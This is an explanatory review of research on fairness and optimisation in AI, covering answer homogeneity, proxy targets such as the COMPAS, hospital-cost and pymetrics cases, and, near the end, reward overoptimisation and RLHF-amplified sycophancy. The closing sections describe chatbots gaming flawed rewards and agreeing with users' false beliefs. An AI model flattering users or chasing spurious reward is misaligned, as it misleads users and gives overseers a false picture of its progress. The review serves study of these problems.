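In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how much current models' answers vary by asking the simplest possible questions, such as "Name a tree." The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 questions, each asked up to eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

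For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers people gave in an earlier psychological study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. When models did not give the top answer, they often agreed on the second most common one. For example, 91% of their condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Asking several chatbots for a second opinion may therefore add less than you might expect. The people were American undergraduates from about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

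Preference training looks like the obvious culprit, but it doesn't seem to be the main one here. Parikh also tested models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all 105 models rose like this:

| Stage of training | Share matching the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 23% |
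| After training on example answers | 54% |
| After training on preferences | 58% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 57% |

By far the largest step came from training on example answers, which normally uses log loss rather than maximising a reward such as the agreement score. By the earlier calculation, log loss should preserve whatever spread the examples have, though the examples may be narrow. Part of the step is learning to answer the question, since the text-only model often already ranked the popular answer first. The pattern was similar in two other series of models, where the last stages made little difference. These results for open models may not carry over to the leading companies' products, and naming a tree is very different from answering a moral question. Still, a chatbot may repeat the majority view for reasons other than reward training.

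### Questions with a missing fact

Some questions would have a correct answer if the asker supplied one more fact. BBQ, a well-known test of bias, contains many of them. In one, a Christian man and a Muslim man both run from the scene of an explosion. The question is who probably planted the bomb, and without further evidence the right answer is "unknown".

Software often acts on a model's most probable answer, which can turn a slight preference into a near-rule. Havinga (2026) tested this in *When the Top Answer Decides*, using models built to choose among fixed options. For children's phrases with no clue to the writer's gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", yet when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. On BBQ questions about gender without evidence, another model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65,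 but when it named someone, it chose that person 81% of the time. If a model slightly prefers the same answer in most cases, taking its top answer gives that answer in most cases. This requires no further training, because the maximising happens when the software picks the top answer.

Acting only on confident answers is a natural safeguard, but a model can be confident without evidence simply because the stereotype is strong. Havinga applied the threshold that one maker gives as an example, which for three options means a top probability of at least two thirds. It removed many of the unsupported answers, but in three of the four models with any left, a larger share of the remaining answers was stereotyped. That share rose from 76% to 85% in one model and from 81% to 100% in another, although the second had only 16 answers left. In the fourth model, it fell from 72% to 67%.

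Adding a "can't tell" option helped more. When Havinga offered it for the children's phrases, four of the six models chose it every time and a fifth chose it 92% of the time. The same models were far less sensitive to gender when they had a fuller description. In 70 kinds of decision about people, such as loans and visas, swapping a man for a woman changed only 1% to 3.5% of the top answers, and five of the six models slightly favoured women.

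A chatbot can also ask for the missing fact. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the subject from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% on the full questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. In a separate test, the models filled in a pronoun for a doctor, engineer, nurse or teacher, and those that chose "he" or "she" followed the stereotype for the job.

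The instructions called for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged questions. But Sadi and colleagues note that many tests also reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a request for clarification earn 0, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing with a probability p of being right beats asking only when p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). With a one-point penalty, asking is better below 50% confidence, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

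### Rating answers when several ratings are reasonable

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's output, and they check the judge against human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues show that this check can be unreliable when raters must answer yes or no.

Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty are sure it is toxic, 20 are sure it is harmless, and 50 find either view reasonable. If those 50 all answer "harmless", the vote is 70 to 30 for harmless. If they all answer "toxic", it is 80 to 20 for toxic, although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge that calls the comment toxic scores badly against the first vote, yet 80 of the 100 people would accept its answer.

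Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The final version of their study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using the usual method, which makes raters pick one answer, sometimes performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the researchers' method. They measured performance by their own standard, which counts several answers as legitimate, so someone who wants a single verdict might not accept the comparison.

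Even with better ratings, a website has to decide whether to remove a comment or keep it. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off, the share of readers who must find a comment toxic before the site removes it, as a matter of policy. Two sites may both measure correctly that 40% of readers find a comment toxic, but a site that acts at 50% keeps it and a site that acts at 30% removes it.

### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

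Some of the 40% may be wrong. Raters get tired, misread questions and click the wrong button. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right about a plain fact, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Training a model to give the majority's answer is then the right choice, because preserving the split would preserve the mistakes. The agreement score can't be used to distinguish this case from the shoe question, because both produce the same 60/40 split.

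The simplest way to tell whether a 60/40 split reflects mistakes or real disagreement is to ask the same people again. If everyone believes A but answers B by mistake 40% of the time, a rater will repeat their earlier answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If 60% firmly believe A and 40% firmly believe B, nearly everyone will repeat their earlier answer. Real raters will fall somewhere in between, and some will repeat an answer only because they remember giving it.

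Another test is to supply the missing fact. If raters all agree that shoes come off once they learn the party is in Tokyo, they were answering different questions before. Checking who disagrees also helps. Random slips should not follow income or religion, so a split along those lines suggests different experiences or values. The range of scores from Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model is not enough on its own to explain a disagreement, since they count raters' noise as one of the things that widen it.

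Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters both labelled 19 requests for clarification as incorrect answers, although the written rules said to count them separately. Repeating the test would probably have given the same labels. The researchers found the error by comparing the labels with the rules, and corrected 247 labels across the whole study.

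A group sometimes needs one answer even when its members really disagree. A host has to decide whether guests should take off their shoes, and following the majority is a sensible way to do it. A chatbot rarely has to pick one answer for everyone, because it talks to each user separately. It can ask whose home it is or explain that customs differ, and a person who prefers one answer loses nothing when someone else hears another.

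When one answer has to serve everyone, it matters a great deal whether the same people keep losing. If 100 questions each split people 60/40, with a different minority each time, the majority's answer will suit a typical person about 60 times. If the same 40% are always in the minority, it will never suit them. The average agreement is 0.60 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at that score can't tell which has happened.

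## Rewarding a measurable stand-in for a disputed goal

In the hiring game, every hire succeeds or fails, and the adviser never has to ask what success means. A real employer has to answer that question before a computer can help. Suppose a company wants "good" sales staff, meaning personable ones. It has no direct measure of how personable someone is, so it may use the sales figures it already keeps. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses this example to explain how a broad aim becomes something that a model can predict. The paper calls the predicted quantity, here a stand-in for being personable, the *target variable*.

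Once sales are chosen as the measure of a good employee, the model may forecast them perfectly, but an assistant who spends an hour helping a customer find a cheaper product counts as a poor employee. Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal this, because the check compares its forecasts with actual sales.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in 2016 that the choice of target can disadvantage a group even when nobody intends it. As Passi and Barocas summarise the argument, the chosen quality may be unevenly spread across groups, recorded less accurately for some groups, or harder to predict for them from the available information.

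Inaccurate records are especially hard to notice. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two districts commit an offence in a year, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one district but only a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky. Testing it on new records won't expose the error, because the police produced those records in the same way.

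The target can also depend on which data happen to be available. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American company, and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. It wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep paying.

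The team agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team switched to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads and as ranges rather than exact numbers. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The models could barely distinguish people just above 500 from people just below it, and the company eventually halted the project.

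Matching people to dealers would give someone with a score of 480 a chance if some dealer had financed similar people before, but it would also reproduce the dealers' existing prejudices. A cut-off at 500 might push dealers to consider people they would normally overlook, but it would exclude everyone below the line. The researchers report that the team never explicitly debated these consequences, and that the cost and availability of data mattered far more.

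### Telling a bad measure from a disputed goal

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, separate disagreements about how to measure an idea from disagreements about what the idea means, which they regard as disagreements about values. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine having perfect records of everything that has happened. If people would still disagree about what to reward, the goal itself is in dispute; otherwise, the problem was a bad measure.

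Height is an easy case. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone using these profiles would overestimate the height difference between the sexes. A tape measure would fix this, because people broadly agree on what height is.

COMPAS is an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did White defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Perfect records would not have settled the argument, because both claims can be true, as an invented example shows.

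| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those rated high risk, how many reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Of those who don't reoffend, how many the tool rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to receive one as such a person in the other group. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, it can't equalise both the reliability of its ratings and its error rates, so someone has to decide which matters more. Jacobs and Wallach think people should debate this choice openly, because the defendants it affects can't easily take part when the debate is mathematical.

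Many measures have both problems. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Many American school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Averaging over more years would make such scores more stable but wouldn't settle how much tests should count.

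### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems use commercial software to help choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large hospital. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and treated high costs as a sign of high need. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of predicted costs for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

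The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Among patients at the automatic cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The software didn't use race, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate cost forecast would underestimate Black patients' needs. The researchers suggest barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors as possible reasons for the lower costs.

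The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To calculate this, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. They judged how ill patients were by the illnesses they turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance, so the 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of the disparity's size than as a forecast of what better software would achieve.

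The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the same kind of records, changing only the target. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients whom one model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
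| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the imbalance. Black patients made up 19.2% of actual enrollees, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores.

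The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health and cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and the maker and researchers hoped to build the new target into a later version of the product.

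Other researchers have since revisited the case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for detecting the biased target using records from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how a model's risk factors, as well as its target, affect which patients it identifies.

The problem here is mainly a bad measure of an agreed goal. Few people would defend giving a place to the healthier of two patients because the sicker one had trouble seeing a doctor. But the programme existed partly to save money, so a manager could reasonably prefer to predict avoidable costs, while a doctor might prefer to predict illness. Black patients make up 21.0% of those selected under the first target and 26.7% under the second, and even perfect medical records wouldn't determine which target to use.

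### An advertisement that cost more to show to women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science and technology. The site ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, targeted at men and women over 18. The advertisement reached over 20% more men than women, and the gap was largest among people in their prime career years.

Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the gap doesn't seem to have arisen because the system had learned that women weren't interested. Nor were there too few women on the platform, and the gap didn't follow countries' levels of gender inequality. Price fitted as an explanation. Advertisers compete in an auction for each chance to show something to a user, and reaching women cost more on average. The Lazaridis Institute's summary of the research names women aged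 25 to 34 as an especially sought-after group.

Suppose the careers site will pay 20 cents for anyone's click, while a shop will pay 15 cents for a man's and 30 cents for a woman's because women buy more after clicking. If both advertisements are equally appealing, the site wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, although neither advertiser has tried to keep women from hearing about careers in science. Lambrecht and Tucker found that men also saw more of a similar campaign on three other platforms.

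Better data wouldn't solve this, because the prices were real and the site could count how many women it reached. Someone still has to choose how to spend the money. If showing the advertisement costs 5 cents for a man and 6 cents for a woman, $600 reaches either 12,000 men or about 5,450 men and 5,450 women, which is roughly 1,100 fewer people in total. People would disagree about whether a balanced audience is worth that reduction, and could also disagree about whether the advertiser or the platform should bear the cost.

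The most obvious way for the site to get the balance it wanted was to buy separate campaigns for men and women. When the researchers tried this, the platform refused, because aiming a job advertisement at only one sex breaks American federal law against discrimination.

### Posts that people click and posts that they want

Social media companies want to show people relevant posts and often measure relevance by engagement, meaning clicks, shares, comments and time spent. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that this measure leaves out users' long-term wellbeing, as well as people who never use the platform but suffer from the misinformation it spreads. If outrage holds attention, a system that maximises attention will promote posts that provoke it. Chang argues from examples and presents no new data.

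Clicks can be a bad measure even of what the user wants. Suppose 10% of people who see an angry post click on it, and 30% of those are glad they did, while 6% of people who see a useful post click on it, and 90% of those are glad. Ranking by clicks puts the angry post first, even though only 3% of the people who see it click and are glad they did, compared with 5.4% for the useful post.

In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but risked showing people more of the views they already held.

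Asking users what they want therefore seems to fix part of the measure, but leaves open whether a platform should simply give people what they say they want. If someone sincerely enjoys posts that mock a neighbouring town, a platform that measured this preference more accurately would show them more such posts, and the people of the town would still object. Engagement ranking measures users' wishes badly, and people also dispute how far those wishes should count.

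### Hiring people who resemble the current staff

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford research on 4 million job applications, examines pymetrics, a company whose software screened candidates for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Playing the games as current staff did thus became the stand-in for being a good employee.

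The model recommended about 58% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. To test for unequal treatment, the researchers used an American guideline that compares each group's recommendation rate with that of the most-recommended group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all jobs, the model recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

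Testing each job separately gave a different result. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these received 26% of Black applicants' applications. About 5% failed for Asian applicants, and these received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. Pooling the positions hides such differences because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The true number of failing positions may be higher, since most applicants didn't state their race and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 had done so.

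They also found that, among people who applied for four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would happen to about 3% of them (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. They attribute the excess to so many employers using the same supplier. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one unlucky session could affect applications to several employers.

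In support, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their applications to be equally appealing. Some real applicants may be poor candidates for every job they apply for, so careful employers deciding independently would also reject some of the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

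For the same reason, we can't yet say which fault causes the racial gaps. If the games predict job performance poorly, the tool is a bad measure, and performance records could show this. If they predict it well, the question becomes whether hiring should reward good performance as the employer currently defines it. A company that wants to change how it works might not want more people like its present staff.

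### Whether an explicit measure is still better than none

Every way of choosing people needs some measure. A manager who hires on instinct may be rewarding confidence or a familiar accent, but nobody can retrain that instinct on a different target to see what changes. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital's problem to the cost target because they had the software's inputs, outputs and objective. An explicit measure gives critics something specific to contest, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

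But inspecting the measure may not be enough. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the advertising system's code would not have helped regulators foresee the imbalance. Regulators would have found instructions to keep advertisers' costs down, but would have needed to know about the market for women's attention to see the consequence. People can contest a measure only if they know about it and have some power to change it. Rejected applicants rarely have either, and the pymetrics research was possible only because the company agreed to provide its data.

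Official checks rely on stand-in measures too. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of hiring software, and the official example appears to combine results from different positions and employers. An audit done this way would have reported pymetrics's overall ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the positions that failed.

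## Whether better optimisers do more harm

The claim by Wu and colleagues implies that giving the adviser's job in the hiring game to a more capable model, with the same instructions, can make outcomes worse. An objective that leaves the social question open allows many outcomes, some of them bad. A weak optimiser seldom reaches the bad ones because it stays close to where it started, whereas a strong optimiser acts on small differences in expected reward, some of which are only noise.

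Suppose an adviser has made 100 hires from each of two groups, and estimates that Tufas succeed 91% of the time and Wekis 90%. When the true rates are equal, luck alone usually produces a larger gap than this. Suppose also that the adviser chooses a Tufa over a Weki with odds of exp(0.01/T), where a smaller T makes it follow its estimates more closely. It hires a Tufa 52% of the time at T = 0.1, 73% at T = 0.01 and practically always at T = 0.001. Telling the adviser that the gap is probably luck would not change its choice, because Tufas would still have the higher estimated success rate.

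The doubtful part of this argument is its claim about weak optimisers, because staying near the starting point protects people only if that starting point was fair. At the company Li and colleagues studied, a weak optimiser would have left recruiters interviewing far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the exploring algorithm would have chosen.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

A test can favour one group at a high cut-off even when both groups have the same average. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 1.2 in the second.

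| Cut-off | First group above it | Second group above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

An employer who accepts anyone above average treats the groups alike. But if the groups are the same size and the employer accepts only people who score above 3, 82% of those accepted come from the second group. The cut-off here sets the *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly the process selects for a high score.

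If abilities really vary more in the second group, it contains more of the best people. But suppose instead that ability has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups and the rest of the spread in scores is measurement error, which is larger in the second group, perhaps because the test suits that group's schooling less well. The best prediction of someone's ability is then 0.64 times their score in the first group (0.8²/1²) and 0.44 times their score in the second (0.8²/1.2²). Among people who score above 2, average ability is 1.52 in the first group and 1.11 in the second.

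This could also start a stereotype. On average, those high scorers fall short of their scores by 0.9 in the first group and 1.4 in the second. An employer who notices the difference may conclude that people from the second group test well but work badly, although the two groups are equally able.

A better optimiser would allow for the noise and rank people by predicted ability. The next table compares three rules that each select 3.5% of all applicants.

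| Rule | Share from the first group | Average ability of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 32% | 1.24 |
| Same fraction of each group | 50% | 1.29 |
| Highest predicted ability | 68% | 1.31 |

Ranking by predicted ability selects abler people and exactly reverses the imbalance. The employer has less reliable information about the second group, so its predictions for them stay closer to the average and fewer of them score above a high cutoff. The crude and careful optimisers both treat equally able groups unequally, but in opposite directions. Selecting the same fraction of each group lowers the average ability of those selected by only 0.02 compared with the best rule.

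That loss depends on the groups being equally able. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies selection when the decision-maker's estimates are noisier for one group. In its experiment on Indian engineering entrance exams, equal selection rates could lower the quality of the chosen candidates when few were selected and real differences between the groups outweighed the difference in noise. According to the paper, when selection has two stages, such as a screening test followed by an interview, applying a fairness rule only at the first stage can make the final result less fair.

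The disappointment with high scorers is an instance of a general problem in decision-making that Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If you estimate the value of several options and choose the highest estimate, the choice tends to turn out worse than you expected, because you have partly selected for overestimates. In their simplest example, quoted in the online explainer *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. It rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with 100.

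Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007, but they still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Disappointment is therefore greatest when options are nearly tied, which is also when an objective leaves the social question open. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Multiplying the test scores by 0.64 and 0.44 does this. It removes the disappointment but, as the table shows, does not make the selection equal.

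### Newer models sorted more

The evidence about language models comes from the hiring game. Within most model families, the newer or larger models sorted the invented groups more sharply. In the most striking comparison, Wu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4's stratification index averaged 1.79, more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku must therefore have scored roughly 0.2, which is about what random hiring produces, while Sonnet 4 gave nearly every group its own kind of job. The ratio itself isn't very meaningful, because random hiring also scores above zero.

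Wu and colleagues suggest this is because better models draw more precise inferences from past results. A strong model notices and acts on a Tufa lawyer's success forty lines earlier, which a weak model may largely ignore. One of the study's co-authors made a similar point to MIT Technology Review, according to Tech Brew, saying that generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for".

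Over the same generations, scores improved on BBQ, the test that asks single questions such as who probably planted a bomb. Closer reading may explain both trends. A model that reads carefully will notice when a BBQ question gives no evidence, and will answer "unknown". The hiring game doesn't accept "unknown", and its transcript does contain evidence, though very little, so the same model could sort more in the game. An employer who chose a model by its BBQ score could well end up with one that sorts more than most. Wu and colleagues conclude that tests of single answers may miss what models do to a society over many decisions.

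### Whether newer means better at optimising

The trend supports the argument from strength only if the newer models are better optimisers at this task, which the experiment does not show. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation, while Claude Sonnet 4 was a mid-sized model released more than a year later and trained differently. The newer model may have become a better optimiser by learning to follow results more closely, or it may instead have picked up the assumption that every group has a speciality.

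The question can't be settled from the score either, because every city has the same expected score when the groups are equal. Wu and colleagues ran a game in which the groups differed, but only with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its results can't show whether there is a trend across model generations. They also left the reasoning models out of the game with a 10% success rate because of the cost, so o3, which sorted most sharply, was not tested under the conditions in which a good optimiser has most reason to move on.

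A fairer test would have several generations of one model family play two games, one with equal groups and one in which the best group succeeds 90% of the time and the others 50%. If the models that sort more in the first game also earn more in the second, the same skill probably explains both. If they sort more but earn no more, something other than better optimising explains the trend.

The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.4, already have successors. Chen tested some of these in experiments on dividing points between groups, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly followed precedent. This gives some reason to doubt that the trend simply continues.

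### One-off decisions by recent models

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on separate decisions about people. They wrote fictional profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and presented each profile under six names, each suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In June and August 2026 they collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

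Morla and colleagues found little bias. Of 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions, four showed differences between the groups that were too consistent to be chance. All four were in hiring, and in each, applicants with names suggesting White men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Sonnet advanced 50% of these applicants and 65% of those with names suggesting Black women. Morla and colleagues consider the direction of the differences the finding least likely to replicate.

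More capable models showed no sign of being more biased. When the models decided directly, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for one applicant averaged 11.6 points with Haiku, 5.6 with Sonnet and 4.2 with Fable. These gaps were about what each model's variation between identical requests would produce. An applicant's score therefore depended more on luck with Haiku than with Fable, and in that sense the larger models did less harm.

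A first draft of the study reported a substantial disparity because the researchers compared the spread of six scores with the difference between two. Even with purely random scores, the spread of six is about 2.25 times as large. As in the optimiser's curse, this happens because the highest of six scores is likely to be luckier than the higher of two.

These results don't contradict the hiring game. In AgentFairBench, every decision is a fresh request and the model never learns how earlier applicants turned out, so early luck can't affect later decisions. The study also found no rise in bias with "increasing agency", but its four levels differ only in the instructions, such as asking the model to reason first or to imagine a panel. None of them lets a model act and learn from the result. Together with the BBQ scores, the study suggests that recent models are fairly even-handed in single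 decisions, but it doesn't show how they behave over a long series.

### Pushing a flawed reward too far

In the hiring game, the reward correctly measures what the mayor asked for. Older research covers strong optimisers whose reward is partly wrong, as with the hospital that used cost instead of need. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a goal with several parts, only some of which the reward measures. If all the parts depend on the same resources, an optimiser keeps moving resources from the unmeasured parts to the measured ones, and under fairly general conditions the overall value eventually falls. A city that rewards its managers only for smooth roads may get better roads at first, and later close its libraries to pay for more roadwork.

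Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better optimisers do more harm by giving agents deliberately flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the true measure, and sometimes the decline was abrupt. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) studied reward models for chatbots, using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its verdicts. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the scores the large model gave the chatbot's answers first rose and then fell.

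Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, offers a compact way to see why. He splits the reward into a true part q, the probability that an answer is acceptable, and a spurious part s, something that raters reward although it doesn't make the answer acceptable:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

In his example α is 0.6, and a chatbot has three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
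|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flashy but poor | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks reasonable at the start because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, and the flashy answer that it overrates rarely appears. Gans shows that acceptability starts at 0.743 and approaches 0.4 as optimisation gets very strong. The values in between follow from the usual formula for training with a penalty β on departures from the starting model, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

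| Penalty β | Chance of the flashy answer | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward rises throughout the table, while acceptability rises and then falls, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Moderate optimisation pressure mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, further pressure mainly replaces the good answer with the flashy one, which has a slightly higher reward. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress, and one who checked acceptability at β = 0.05 would have good reason to expect it to keep rising.

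Gans also proves that if the reward equals acceptability, training on it can only help, however strong the optimisation pressure. The damage in the example comes from the spurious part of the reward, and the strength of the pressure determines how much of that part reaches the user.

Agreeing on what counts as acceptable is harder when people weigh qualities differently. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for frankness and 0.5 for tact, and another scores the reverse. Half the users weigh frankness at 60% and tact at 40%, and the other half do the opposite. A chatbot that gives each answer half the time is worth 0.70 to everybody. If the developer adopts the first group's weights and optimises hard, the chatbot always gives the frank answer, which is worth 0.74 to the first group and 0.66 to the second. The stronger optimiser makes the second group worse off even though no part of the reward is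 spurious. Gans calls the general version of this loss a "capability tax", and shows that a system can avoid it by keeping a range of answers and choosing once it knows the user's weights.

### Source or amplifier

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) seem to contradict the claim about better optimisers. They study *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, which often increases after training on human preferences. They argue that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", so the biases must come from the reward.

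The proof starts from the same training formula, which gives more weight to answers with higher rewards. It shows that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour have more weight, on average, than answers without it. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a false belief earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. The table shows how often a chatbot agrees if it starts at 20%.

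| Penalty β | Agreeing earns 0.1 more | Equal rewards | Agreeing earns 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 20% | 0.2% |

A small difference in the reward can determine whether more optimisation pressure makes a chatbot flatter users or criticise them honestly. Moderate pressure also has a much smaller effect if the chatbot initially assigns a very high probability to the facts and hardly ever agrees with the user's false belief.

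Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion to each. For every question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Drafting more answers made the chatbot agree with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest.

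This is good evidence for their view, because the difference in reward they measured on one model's answers predicted how another model would change. They caution, however, that under strong optimisation pressure a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh a lower average, so the direction of change can reverse as pressure grows. Gans's flashy answer is an example. The bias is in the reward from the beginning, but weak optimisation does not reveal it.

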